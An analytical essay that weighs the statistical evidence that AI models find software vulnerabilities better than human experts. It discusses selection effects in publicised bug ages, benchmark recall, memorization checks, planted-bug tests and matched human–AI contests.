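Companies and journalists choose the most striking bugs to write about. Anthropic put the age of the EDK II flaw in the title of its announcement. Mozilla published 12 of its Firefox bug reports, called the selection "somewhat arbitrary", and gave ages for only two, which were 15 and 20 years old. Readers are more likely to remember those two than the other ten.

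At the average rate of discovery, a randomly chosen vulnerability has about a one in 700 chance of lasting 27 years. A team that finds n vulnerabilities has a chance of

1 − (699/700)^n

of finding at least one that old. This is 0.14 per cent for one find, 13 per cent for 100, and 90 per cent for the 1,587 of Mythos Preview's findings that reviewers had confirmed as real by May 2026. Those came from a much larger pool. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities of all severities. An announced age of 27 years is mostly a sign that the team found a lot of bugs. If the team also publishes the number, the age adds almost nothing, unless the model is especially good at finding the hard bugs that old code tends to contain.

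The record age of a discovered bug will also keep rising as more teams search. It rose from 27 years in April to 31.5 in October, when The IT Nerd published comments on the EPICS flaws. It could have risen this much even if no system had improved.

A similar effect arises across companies. If 50 companies are searching and each has a 5 per cent chance of a find remarkable enough for the news, the chance that at least one makes the news is 92 per cent. If they had better systems that gave each a 50 per cent chance, a headline would be practically certain. The headline therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the better systems. If we had picked one company before the search and it succeeded, the ratio would be 10.

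Selection can also inflate the first figures a company releases. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 per cent of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and had confirmed that severity for only 62.4 per cent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but we would expect a fall like this if the clearest and most serious cases had gone to reviewers first.

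### Ranking the evidence

The table goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What could produce it without superior skill |
|---|---|
| The age of a single bug | Luck, neglect, or a choice among many finds |
| A count of bugs | Greater effort, or code that few people had searched |
| A count per unit of effort | Neglected code, or different blind spots |
| Recall on known bugs | Memory, or a list of bugs that suits the model |
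| A matched contest with experts | Chance, or an unrepresentative choice of code or experts |

The number of bugs a model finds is better evidence than the age of any one bug, because an ordinary searcher can easily find one old bug but not hundreds without extra effort. The count should include only previously unknown bugs. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If those discussions began before the model found the flaws, only about 650 bear on whether AI notices what people miss.

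Dividing the number of bugs found by the effort spent rules out the simplest rival explanation, that the model found more only because it searched more. But a high rate may still reflect how little anyone had searched the code before. Recall, the share of known bugs that a searcher finds, is stronger evidence because it also counts the bugs missed. This holds only if experts take the same test and the model has not seen the answers. Otherwise, I would not rank recall above a well-documented count of bugs per unit of effort.

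HoF-Bench shows how much a recall figure can depend on the test. The best model scored 68 per cent, but Simecek and colleagues told every model which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code. AI systems had also originally found all 95 vulnerabilities, so the list contains none that only people can find. The score rose with more attempts, as a single attempt found on average about two-thirds of what the same model found in four.

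A matched contest ranks highest because both sides search the same code with the same resources. Neglect, effort and the age of the software then affect both equally, so a difference in their results is much better evidence of a difference in skill.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A company could remove the publicity effect by naming its targets in advance and publishing every result, including searches that found nothing. For example, it could list 20 programs and state the budget for each and the kinds of flaw that count. Carlini and colleagues took a step in this direction by publishing hashes of reports they had to keep secret. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document, so readers can later check that the report already existed in April. But the researchers chose which reports to hash, and readers can't learn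 about failed searches from hashes of successful ones.

The main weakness of this test is delay. Companies can't safely publish flaws before maintainers fix them, and according to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8 per cent of the findings in Anthropic's project had reached a maintainer after five months. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company withholds details and in effect asks people to trust it. A company could also try programs in private first, then name only those where it had already succeeded. Plans also change during research, and Rubin (2025) argues that departures from a plan announced in advance make a test less severe by an unknown amount.

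In another test, researchers give the model code as it stood just before people found a flaw in it, and see whether the model finds the flaw too. People must have found the flaw after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't be recalling it from that data. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of how well models filter out false alarms, used flaws dated 10 to 12 months after that cutoff.

 

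*Sifting the Noise* also describes a simple check for memorization. The researchers gave three models only the name of each case in a standard test set and asked whether that case was vulnerable. All three did no better than guessing.

Tests on frozen code have their own problems. Later models will train on the answers, and Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Test* that using recent flaws only postpones this. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) likewise describes recent flaws as only a partial remedy. Scoring can also be unfair, because a model that finds a different real flaw may get no credit. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents working on known flaws exposed two new ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and one of these earned a $20,000 bounty. The main problem is that people eventually found every flaw in such a test, so a perfect score would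 show only that the model can find what people can find.

When researchers plant bugs in code, they know how many there are to find. Neither people nor models can have read about these bugs beforehand, and both can search the same code. The AI Cyber Challenge used this method, though without a human comparison. The method's weakness is that planted bugs can differ from real ones. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models did substantially worse on flaws from real projects than on artificial ones. A planted bug also reflects its author's idea of what is hard to find, and a model may recognise the author's style.

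Shi and colleagues ask a model to construct an input that makes a real program take a particular branch deep in its code. They keep a working input hidden as proof that the task is possible, and they use neither planted bugs nor lists of known ones. The best of 15 combinations of model and scaffold succeeded in 55 per cent of tasks. The test precisely measures one skill needed to find bugs, but a model can reach a faulty line of code without noticing the fault.

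The most direct test of the popular claim would give experts and the model equal budgets. If the two sides are equally good, each find is as likely to come from one as from the other. Suppose the experts find 4 bugs and the model finds 12. An equally skilled model would make at least 12 of the 16 finds less than 4 per cent of the time, so it would have passed a fairly severe test. If the experts found only 1 bug and the model 3, the evidence would be weak, because an equally skilled model would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that finds are independent, but one insight often reveals several similar bugs, so a real contest would need more finds. The organisers would also have to choose between equal money and equal hours, which could produce different winners.

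Finally, researchers could have experts search code that a model has already searched. Any competent search would leave fewer bugs to find, so the experts would search three copies of the same program: one not yet searched, one already searched by the model, and one already searched by other experts. If they found 10 bugs in the first copy, 4 in the second and 7 in the third, the model would have removed about 60 per cent of the bugs experts can find, and the other experts about 30 per cent.

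With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck. If the two earlier searches had been equally good, a split at least as favourable to the model as 4 against 7 would occur 27 per cent of the time. With ten programs and the same averages, the split would be 40 against 70, and that probability would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Such a study would be expensive, and the organisers would have to decide whether the experts may use AI. Allowing it would make the study a test of what people add to a model, but banning it would make the experts work in a way that most of them have already abandoned.
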